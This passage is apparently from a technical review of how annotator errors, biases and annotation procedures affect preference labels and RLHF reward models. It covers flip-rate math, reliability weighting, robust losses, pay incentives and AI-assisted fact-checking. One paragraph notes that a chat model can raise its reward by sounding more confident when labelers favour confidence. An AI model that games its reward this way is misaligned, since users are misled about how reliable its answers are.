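Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This analysis did not use repeated or equivalent prompts. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated, for each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's ratings

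A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers treated high ratios as a sign of unstable preferences, but prompts within a theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose a privacy theme includes a question about clearing browser history and a request for a stranger's home address. An annotator who rates them 5 and 95 may be judging more carefully than one who rates both 90, yet the wider gap contributes to a higher ratio.

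Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency skews scores towards leniency and so will not average out. Another explanation is that strict annotators give high scores to nearly everything in a harmful theme, which automatically produces a low ratio.

To measure the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with using everyone, using only the half with lower inconsistency ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the other half changed it on 11. Discarding any half of the annotators can change verdicts on prompts that score close to 50, so without a comparison to randomly chosen halves, it is unclear how many of these changes were due to the inconsistency ratio. The result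 does show that a verdict from five people can depend on which five are chosen.

### How far the criticism applies to preference pairs

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preference tasks probably do draw on stable preferences, particularly those where the answers clearly differ in quality. They are mainly concerned with subjects on which people have to weigh values, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support. The Llama 2 figures fit that concession, since strong preferences were far easier to predict than weak ones.

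Scores on a 100-point scale can also move without any change in preference. Someone who rates answer A at 80 and answer B at 60 on Monday, then gives them 60 and 40 on Friday, has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers A. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task. In the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same pair twice, so nobody knows how often those annotators would change their choice.

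The researchers also respond to several objections, including that annotators were simply not paying attention. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. But people who pass such a check can still lose concentration later, and they have little reason to take care over a greeting. A score of 10 for "Hi there!" is equally uninformative for training whether it came from boredom or from the lack of an opinion.

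A stronger objection is that errors average out over thousands of labels, or that a better statistical model of annotators could correct for them. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the errors mostly go in one direction, citing the link between inconsistency ratios and lenient scores, but this evidence has the problem described above. They say the effect on trained models is still an open question.

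Their practical advice is sounder. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify people who answer at random but not to rank the rest. An annotator whose true repeat rate is 80% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 items. No number of repeats will identify an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive".

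### Does high agreement show good data?

High agreement is good evidence of quality when questions have right answers and annotators make their mistakes independently. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) ranked workers by how often they matched the consensus and removed the bottom quarter. A later check against the correct answers gave a very similar ranking.

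The link between agreement and accuracy can be much weaker. Across the text-classification tasks in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), their correlation was 0.36, so agreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time at one setting and 97% at a less random one, but reducing randomness makes a model repeat its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

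Labels can be useful even when agreement between annotators is low. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot answers. The alpha between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, but the alpha between the workers' average and OpenAI's o3 model was 0.58. This suggests that the average contained a clearer signal than individual judgments.

The right level of agreement also depends on which of Coyne's three roles annotators have. A project that measures public opinion should expect people to differ, and pushing them to agree can make the data worse. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by how violent they were. Their categories produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

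## What theory predicts about errors in preference labels

Agreement rates measure how often annotators disagree, but not how wrong labels affect a reward model trained on them. Probability theory can partly predict those effects. Random mistakes weaken what the reward model learns, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. When most annotators make the same mistake, the reward model learns that mistake, and more labels only reinforce it.

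### What random flips do to the scores

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat errors as random flips. Each label has the same probability *e* of recording the opposite of the true preference, for example because of a misclick. If *p* is the share of true preferences for answer A, the share of recorded labels for A is

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

The first term on the left covers preferences for A that annotators recorded correctly. The second covers preferences for B that were mislabeled as preferences for A.

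If *p* is 0.80 and the flip rate *e* is 0.2, the recorded rate falls to 0.68. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the odds, so the reward model's learned gap shrinks from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The table gives other cases with the same flip rate.

| True preference rate | Recorded rate | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
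| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The better answer still scores higher in every row. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why:

recorded rate − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

When *e* is below one half, the two sides have the same sign. At one half, every recorded rate is 0.50, so the labels contain no information. Above one half, the order reverses.

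The learned gap shrinks most for strong preferences. From the second row to the top row, the true gap grows by a factor of 3.3, but the learned gap grows by a factor of only 1.8. A reward model could therefore rank a dangerous answer below a clumsy one and still greatly understate how much worse it is. During RLHF, a developer can offset uniform shrinkage by lowering β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but that doesn't correct uneven shrinkage.

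*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also describes a form of carelessness in which an annotator's level of care multiplies the score gap between the two responses. At half the normal level of care, a 99% preference becomes 91%, whereas random flips at a rate of 0.2 reduce it to 79%. Misclicks are as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones, so they fit the random-flip model. Hurried reading probably fits the score-gap model better, because a hurried annotator can still spot a terrible answer.

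### How many more labels a developer needs

Flips reduce the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To get the same precision, a developer therefore needs about

1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. For example, if 60% of people prefer A, about 100 labels put the result two standard errors above an even split. With 20% flips, the recorded rate is 56% and the same confidence takes about 280 labels.

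Developers rarely collect 100 labels for one pair. Instead, the averaging happens across pairs that share a feature, such as thousands of pairs in which one answer contains a factual error.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor for a corrected version of DPO. Their proof of how well the trained model performs assumes that a few fixed features of an answer determine its probability in a simple way, and that the starting model's answers cover those features well. Large language models are more complicated, so the factor is more useful for judging how quickly the harm from label errors grows than for setting a labeling budget.

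### Why shared bias is different

Suppose 70% of annotators always choose the longer answer and the other 30% always choose the more accurate one. Suppose also that the longer answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs. Everyone labels those pairs correctly, but in the other 30% of pairs, 70% of labels are wrong.

Overall, 21% of the labels are wrong, almost the same as in the random example. But the flip rate is zero when length and accuracy favor the same response and 70% when they favor different ones. Because 70% is above one half, the reward model learns the wrong order for the pairs that could have trained it to score accuracy above length.

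Taking a majority vote over more labels makes this worse. On a pair where the shorter answer is better, a single label is wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, a majority of 11 92%, and a majority of 101 almost always. Measuring agreement doesn't reveal the problem, because two of these annotators would agree on 87% of all pairs, compared with 67% if they made the same number of errors at random.

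Length is only one possible bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. A chat model can raise its score under such a bias by sounding more confident, whereas randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour any style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. The preference model has no separate term for a shared bias, so the bias becomes part of the score.

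### What a majority vote can correct

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

If all three annotators make their mistakes on the same 20% of pairs, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the extra votes don't improve accuracy. Differences in difficulty between pairs also reduce the gain from majority voting. Suppose annotators are 95% accurate on half the pairs and 65% accurate on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of three is right only 86% of the time.

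Even when errors are independent, voting can be a poor use of money. A majority vote among three annotators cuts the flip rate from 20% to 10.4%, so by the formula above a developer needs 1.6 voted pairs to match one error-free pair. That takes 4.8 labels, compared with 2.8 if each pair gets a single label. This supports OpenAI's decision to collect mostly single labels for its summaries, provided new pairs cost little to produce.

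Voting also makes real disagreement look like certainty. If 60% of people prefer a playful answer, a majority of 101 voters would favour it about 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on such combined labels can reward a chat model for firmly taking one side on questions that divide people.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A developer can give some votes more weight than others. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates without an answer key. A simple version works as follows:

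1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at each correct label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of error.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible label, giving more weight to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

If errors are independent, the right weight for an annotator's vote is ln(q / (1 − q)), where *q* is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%. If one annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A and two with 60% choose B, A is correct with a probability of 80%, even though the majority chose B.

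In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this to preference pairs. They estimate how often each annotator records "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true preference, which can reveal someone who marks ties to avoid deciding. They discard probable ties and give the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. If all annotators are equally reliable, a pair with a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and one with a 5–0 vote gets 0.88.

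On MultiPref, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 model against GPT-4 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The estimate also classified 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12% with ordinary voting, so part of the gain may have come from discarding close pairs. Removing the pairs on which annotators were least confident gave a win rate of 36.1%, which suggests that discarding close pairs does not explain the whole gain.

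The method needs many labels from each person. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated the first labels on all pairs as one person's, the second labels as another's, and so on. An improvement on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the method can measure an individual's reliability.

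Shared bias is a more serious problem. In the length example, if enough people voted, the consensus would favour the longer answer on every pair. Annotators who always chose the longer answer would appear to be right 100% of the time, and those who chose the more accurate answer only 70%. The method would then give the careful minority less weight. Models that use a single reliability number for each person also can't account for differences between subjects, such as when someone judges code well but knows little about medicine.

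### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Instead of identifying unreliable people, a developer can change the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues compare two corrections. The conservative loss mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the opposite label:

conservative loss = (1 − e) × loss(recorded label) + e × loss(opposite label)

This discourages the model from becoming too certain, but it shrinks the scores a second time. With *e* at 0.2, a true preference rate of 0.80 leads to a prediction of 0.61, lower than the recorded 0.68. The robust loss subtracts the second term instead:

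robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on error-free labels when averaged over random flips. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the score gap in the pasta comparison from the first section.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Average with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.38 | −0.62 | +0.18 |
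| Conservative | +0.18 | −0.42 | +0.06 |
| Robust | +0.71 | −0.96 | +0.38 |

The robust loss restores the push of 0.38 that error-free labels would give, but it does so by strengthening the push from every label, including the wrong ones. Training therefore still needs more data to average out the errors.

In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues had a model write film reviews and reversed 40% of the preference labels at random, so they knew the flip rate. On a scale where 1 is the most positive, reviews averaged 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with the conservative loss.

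With real annotators, the flip rate is unknown, and one label per comparison isn't enough to estimate it. A recorded preference rate of 0.68 fits both a true rate of 0.80 with 20% flips and a true rate of 0.68 with no flips. If a developer assumes 30% flips, the corrected rate becomes 0.95, which makes disagreement look like near-unanimity even if it came from ordinary differences of taste. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by testing several values on held-out data, but held-out labels with the same errors don't settle which explanation is right.

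*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. The agreement rates of 63% to 77% in early datasets would imply flip rates of about 13% to 25% if every pair had one right answer and errors were independent. Neither condition holds, so the comparison is only a rough check.

A single flip rate is also unrealistic. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the share of correct labels depends on both the annotator's ability and the difference between the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair of answers, based on their length, how predictable their wording is, and the model's own scores. If the estimate exceeds one half, training can push the model toward the answer recorded as worse.

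When Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels according to such features, a small model trained with the robust loss chose the better answer in 48% of test pairs, compared with 71% for their method. They had reversed every pair above a chosen threshold, so the errors were closer to shared bias than to random error.

The result shows that a method can sometimes undo a systematic error, but only if it can distinguish the error from a real preference. The paper's method initially relies on what the language model learns early in training. If most annotators favour longer responses from the start, the model may learn that preference first and treat the correct labels as flipped. Without added label flips, the win rate was 66.9% for the paper's method and 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

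### Does preference strength help?

Developers can also use annotators' stated confidence. Meta's margin loss for Llama 2 requires a larger score gap when an annotator marks a stronger preference. With a true preference rate of 0.80 and a margin of 1 on every label, the score gap that minimizes the loss rises from 1.39 to 2.15. The larger gap counteracts the shrinkage from flipped labels, but Meta set the margins by hand rather than deriving them from an error rate.

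Meta tested two sets of margins on Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. The small margins ran from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest, and the large ones from 0 to 3.

| Accuracy on test pairs | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

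The overall gain was at most half a percentage point, and Meta reported no error estimate. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that this could affect reinforcement learning.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) instead multiplies the loss by the preference strength, from 1 to 3. If the annotator gave the highest strength and the score gap is already 3, the margin loss is still 0.69, the same as for a random guess, while the scaled loss is 0.15. Scaling also gives less weight to slight preferences, where annotation errors are more common. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) notes that scaling outperformed the margin loss.

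Both methods assume that annotators use the strength labels in the same way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises them for not modelling how people choose between "slightly better" and "better", and proposes learning the boundaries between labels from the data. That would remove the hand-picked numbers, but a single shared set of boundaries would still be wrong if a cautious annotator's "slightly better" meant the same as someone else's "significantly better".

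### Paying annotators to take care

The methods so far take the errors as given. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how a company could pay annotators to make fewer errors. In their model, an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability *η* and otherwise picks a response at random. This is the flip model with e = (1 − η) / 2, so an annotator who is careful 60% of the time has a flip rate of 20%.

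The company can't observe *η* directly. If it has an expert label some of the same pairs, the expected agreement is

(1 + cη) / 2

where *c* measures how clearly the annotator's and the expert's preferences point the same way. On a close pair, where each would choose A 70% of the time, *c* is only 0.16. A fully careful annotator would then agree with the expert on 58% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time on 56.4%. To separate the two by two standard errors, the company would need about 3,800 checks. On three of four real datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator.

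They recommend showing annotators some pairs twice. If a fully careful annotator repeats their own choice 95% of the time, *c* becomes 0.9 and the other annotator repeats 86% of choices. About 60 repeated pairs are then enough to tell the two apart.

The company then bases pay on the result. It wants careful labels at low cost, while annotators weigh their pay against the effort of being careful and can turn the job down. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts by how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could see *η*:

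| Contract | How it pays | Shortfall with *n* checked items |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | A fixed bonus for passing a threshold | Proportional to 1 / √(n log n) |
| Linear | More pay for each consistent answer | Proportional to 1 / n |

Halving the shortfall takes roughly twice as many checks under the linear contract and almost four times as many under the bonus contract. A bonus gives a strong incentive only to people near the threshold. Someone who is almost certain to pass gains little from taking more care.

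These results assume that the only alternative to careful work is tossing a coin. Real annotators can be consistent with little effort by always choosing the longer answer or remembering what they clicked before. Paying for consistency could therefore encourage the shared bias that extra labels can't correct. The model also assumes that the company knows how often careful people repeat themselves. A repeat rate of 86% could come from someone who is careful 80% of the time, or from a fully careful person with unsettled views. Gold items on which the longer answer is wrong would help catch shortcuts that repeated pairs miss.

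### Using ordinary users as annotators

Chatbot users sometimes see two answers and pick one. They know what they meant to ask, but a company can't easily give them gold items or make them repeat a comparison. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer at a rate of *μ*, a user with attentiveness *η* should choose it at a rate of

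½ + η × (μ − ½)

Suppose *μ* is 0.9 and a user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time. The estimate of *η* is then 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. With 50 choices from that user, the margin of error is about ±0.3. Cai and Li improve the estimate by also estimating how attentiveness varies across all users. They then train only on labels from users who seem attentive enough.

In a simulation, 400 users each labelled 50 pairs of answers. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the other choices were random. In one test, keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 58% to 64%. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users both chose each side about half the time.

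The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. Cai and Li also assumed that *μ* was known and the same for everyone, although they discuss ways to relax this. Real users ask different questions and want different things. A careful reader who likes the weaker model's shorter answers could choose them half the time, and the filter would classify that person as careless.

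## Experiments that change what annotators see and how they answer

Developers can also improve labels by changing the annotation task. They can ask for ratings instead of choices, write a guideline for each item, hire experts, or show annotators research done by an AI model. Nvidia and the Chinese company Skywork AI trained reward models on labels from different procedures. Most other experiments evaluate only the labels, so they can show that annotators became more accurate or consistent but not that a model improved.

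### Ratings or paired choices?

Developers favour paired choices partly because they expect them to be more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They had 33 students on a graduate computer science course label the same pairs in both formats at different times. In one format, students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer, or neither, and marked how much better it was. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

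Two students labelled each pair. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev counted the higher-rated answer as the student's choice:

| | Two students, ratings | Two students, paired choices | One student, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement between students was similar in both formats, which does not support the idea that choices are more reliable.

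Students reached the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that ratings and choices may measure related but different things. However, they did not have students repeat the same format, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes give very different scores to the same answer, so some of the changed verdicts are probably ordinary inconsistency. The pairs that caused the sharpest disagreements also overlapped by only about a quarter between formats. A project that discards disputed pairs would therefore discard mostly different ones depending on the format.

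For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia tested whether a reward model performs differently when trained on ratings of answers than on choices between them. Annotators from Scale AI rated two answers for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one, with no ties allowed, and explained their choice in writing. The ratings and choices therefore covered the same answers. Nvidia started each model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

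| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring preference strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Choices, for a model that writes which answer is better | 90.0 |
| The same, with the annotators' written reasons | 88.1 |

The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to favour either format. Choices did about as well as ratings only when the loss included preference strength, so discarding strength hurt results more than switching formats would have.

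Training on both kinds of label gave the best result, which suggests that they contain partly different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. This may be why Nvidia's early experiments had disappointing results when it converted ratings into pairs instead of asking annotators to choose directly.

The written reasons lowered the score, perhaps because learning to reproduce an explanation is harder than learning to pick the better answer. Nvidia had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations and cautions that a larger or more structured set could give a different result.

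The comparison is also limited because annotators chose between answers they had just rated, so their choices were not independent of the ratings. People who go straight to a choice might weigh the answers differently. For its main chat model results, Nvidia used a reward model trained on both formats, so those results don't show which format leads to a better chat model.

### Confident wording and missed errors

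In either format, annotators can only mark down errors they notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people see. They had five language models write answers normally and with instructions to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or complex. Crowdworkers marked the errors without seeing those instructions. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

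| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. Cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

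The researchers' rates are rough, because each rests on only about 60 answers if they divided the 300 evenly among the five styles. The gap between 12.5% and 24.6% would then be about seven answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But they found factual errors in about 11 times as many authoritative answers as the crowdworkers did, even though the crowdworkers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers' figures already combined several people's judgments of each answer, so trust in a confident tone is the kind of shared bias that a majority vote doesn't remove.

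Asking crowdworkers about each type of error separately did not fully keep one judgment from influencing another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A poor first impression seems to have affected their other judgments.

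Another group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Confident-sounding answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), but that alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident.

### Item guidelines and research tools

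One remedy is to tell annotators what to check in each answer and give them tools for checking it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this by training reward models on the results. They took preference pairs from public datasets and had annotators review them in three ways:

1. Annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers.
2. Annotators also saw notes written by a language model. These gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that particular item.
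3. Annotators followed the full protocol, which added search engines and language models. They had to search the web to check facts and use a language model to run code, but they could not leave the whole decision to a model.

For the pasta question from the first section, an item guideline might tell annotators to check the claim about the boiling point before considering tone or cooking tips.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the seed model | Gain over the previous row |
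|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model, before the new annotation | 71.0 | | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Notes and item guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | +3.2 | +2.1 |

The reported gains of 1.1 and 3.2 points are relative to the seed model, which was trained on an earlier, filtered dataset. Compared with annotation from the conversation alone, the notes added 0.7 points and the full protocol added 2.8.

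The same annotators worked in all three setups and might have remembered their earlier decisions if they had seen the same pairs again. Liu and colleagues therefore used three separate sets of pairs with a similar mix of task types, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, they trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

That difference is about as large as the first two gains in the table, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that either bare annotation or the notes helped. The 2.1-point gain from the tools is much harder to explain by differences between the sets. If annotators used the setups in the order listed, some of the gain could have come from practice. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, did the project's annotation, so a large vendor workforce might benefit less.

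The language models' own judgments probably don't explain the gain either, since filtering the data with models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points in a related test.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often different procedures reproduced their human-verified labels. On objective questions, people without language models matched 81% of these labels, and people working with them matched 87%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76% and 77%. The comparison favours the tools because annotators used similar ones to produce the verified labels. Still, a larger gain on objective questions makes sense, since tools can help people check a fact more easily than decide which of two poems is more moving. Several of the benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, so a project concerned mainly with tone would probably see a smaller gain.

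The item guidelines also affect whose preferences the reward model learns. People rated a sample of 500 guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, so most were reasonable. But an annotator who follows a guideline is partly applying a language model's idea of a good answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. In Coyne's terms, it is better suited to projects in which annotators extend someone else's judgment than to those in which they speak for a community.

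### Does more detailed guidance help by itself?

None of these experiments varies only the length or detail of the guidelines. Skywork introduced the item guideline together with four other kinds of note, so the 0.7-point gain, if real, can't be credited to the guideline alone.

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check answers against a list of errors before giving an overall score, while another group gave only the score. Overall scores were more closely related to the listed errors in the first group. The researchers conclude that the list influenced what people cared about. That is plausible, but people in the first group both marked the errors and gave the scores, which would make the two match better anyway. The checklist group also did more work per pair and earned 60 pence for it instead of 30.

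*DEXA*, the study of non-experts marking up clinical trial reports, tested giving workers examples instead of longer rules. Workers who saw three similar solved sentences beside each new one agreed with experts at an average kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers who had general instructions and a few fixed examples. On phrases describing treatments, the majority vote of three workers with tailored examples matched the experts better than the majority vote of all available workers without them (about 11 per sentence on average).

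The 0.40 came from an earlier study with different workers and a different interface, so the examples may not account for the whole gap. The task also had correct answers, unlike many preference comparisons. Still, the result suggests annotators may benefit more from finding the relevant guidance quickly than from having more of it. A developer could test this by having matched groups of annotators label the same pairs with a one-page guideline, a ten-page guideline, or a short guideline plus a relevant solved example. The developer could then train a reward model on each group's labels.

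### Do experts give better labels than crowdworkers?

Direct comparisons of experts and crowdworkers mostly concern classification. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German-language hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another. A crowd can therefore come close to an expert on a narrow question when each item gets two or more votes.

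*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports less favourable results for crowdworkers. Across texts from 14 research papers, their agreement with human coders averaged an alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low, so many of these tasks were probably hard or ambiguous. Neither study involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

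MultiPref would allow a better test for preference data. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with graduate degrees in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. The *ResponseRank* experiments trained on one label drawn at random from each set of four, which mixes the two groups. Training one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers' would show how much expertise improves the model. The test would need an independent way to compare the models, since a test set labelled by experts would favour the model trained on experts' labels.

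### AI help and over-reliance

AI can also help ordinary annotators without choosing for them. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface in which GPT-4 breaks each answer into short claims. The interface links similar claims in the two answers and fades the less relevant ones. 160 crowdworkers each judged five conversations with this tool and five without it. The tool raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% and added an average of 18 seconds per comparison. The accuracy gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their choices.

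"Accuracy" here means matching the label in Anthropic's dataset. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with those labels, so a choice that differs from the dataset isn't necessarily worse. The study used only ten conversations, and the researchers did not train a model on the new labels.

Factual claims offer a clearer standard. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using labels from high-quality raters as the correct answers. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

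The model was much weaker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. It got 60.5% of these right, while the crowd's majority vote got 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the model could still help people with these hard sentences, even though people were better at them. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups, one unaided and the others with different parts of the model's work. The table shows how some kinds of help changed accuracy compared with the unaided group:

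| What people saw | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better by 8 points | No significant change |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
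| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who saw the model's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the model was right, the best result in any group. But they were also misled when the model was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants relied too much on the model even though the researchers had warned them that the information could be misleading.

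*Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of AI-supported fact-checking, also concludes that access to the underlying evidence strongly affects people's decisions. Written critiques have a more mixed record. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out errors in other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

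The value of AI help also depends on annotators' experience. In a later round with the same pool of crowdworkers, unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate overall. Practice seems to have improved accuracy more than the best form of AI help did, although other conditions may have changed between rounds.

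Practice may also have contributed to the study's best result. Combining the model with crowdworkers who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the model and unaided crowdworkers from the first round. But some of the crowdworkers who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, and the model and unaided crowdworkers from the last round reached 90.3%. The evidence may therefore explain only part of the two-point gain.

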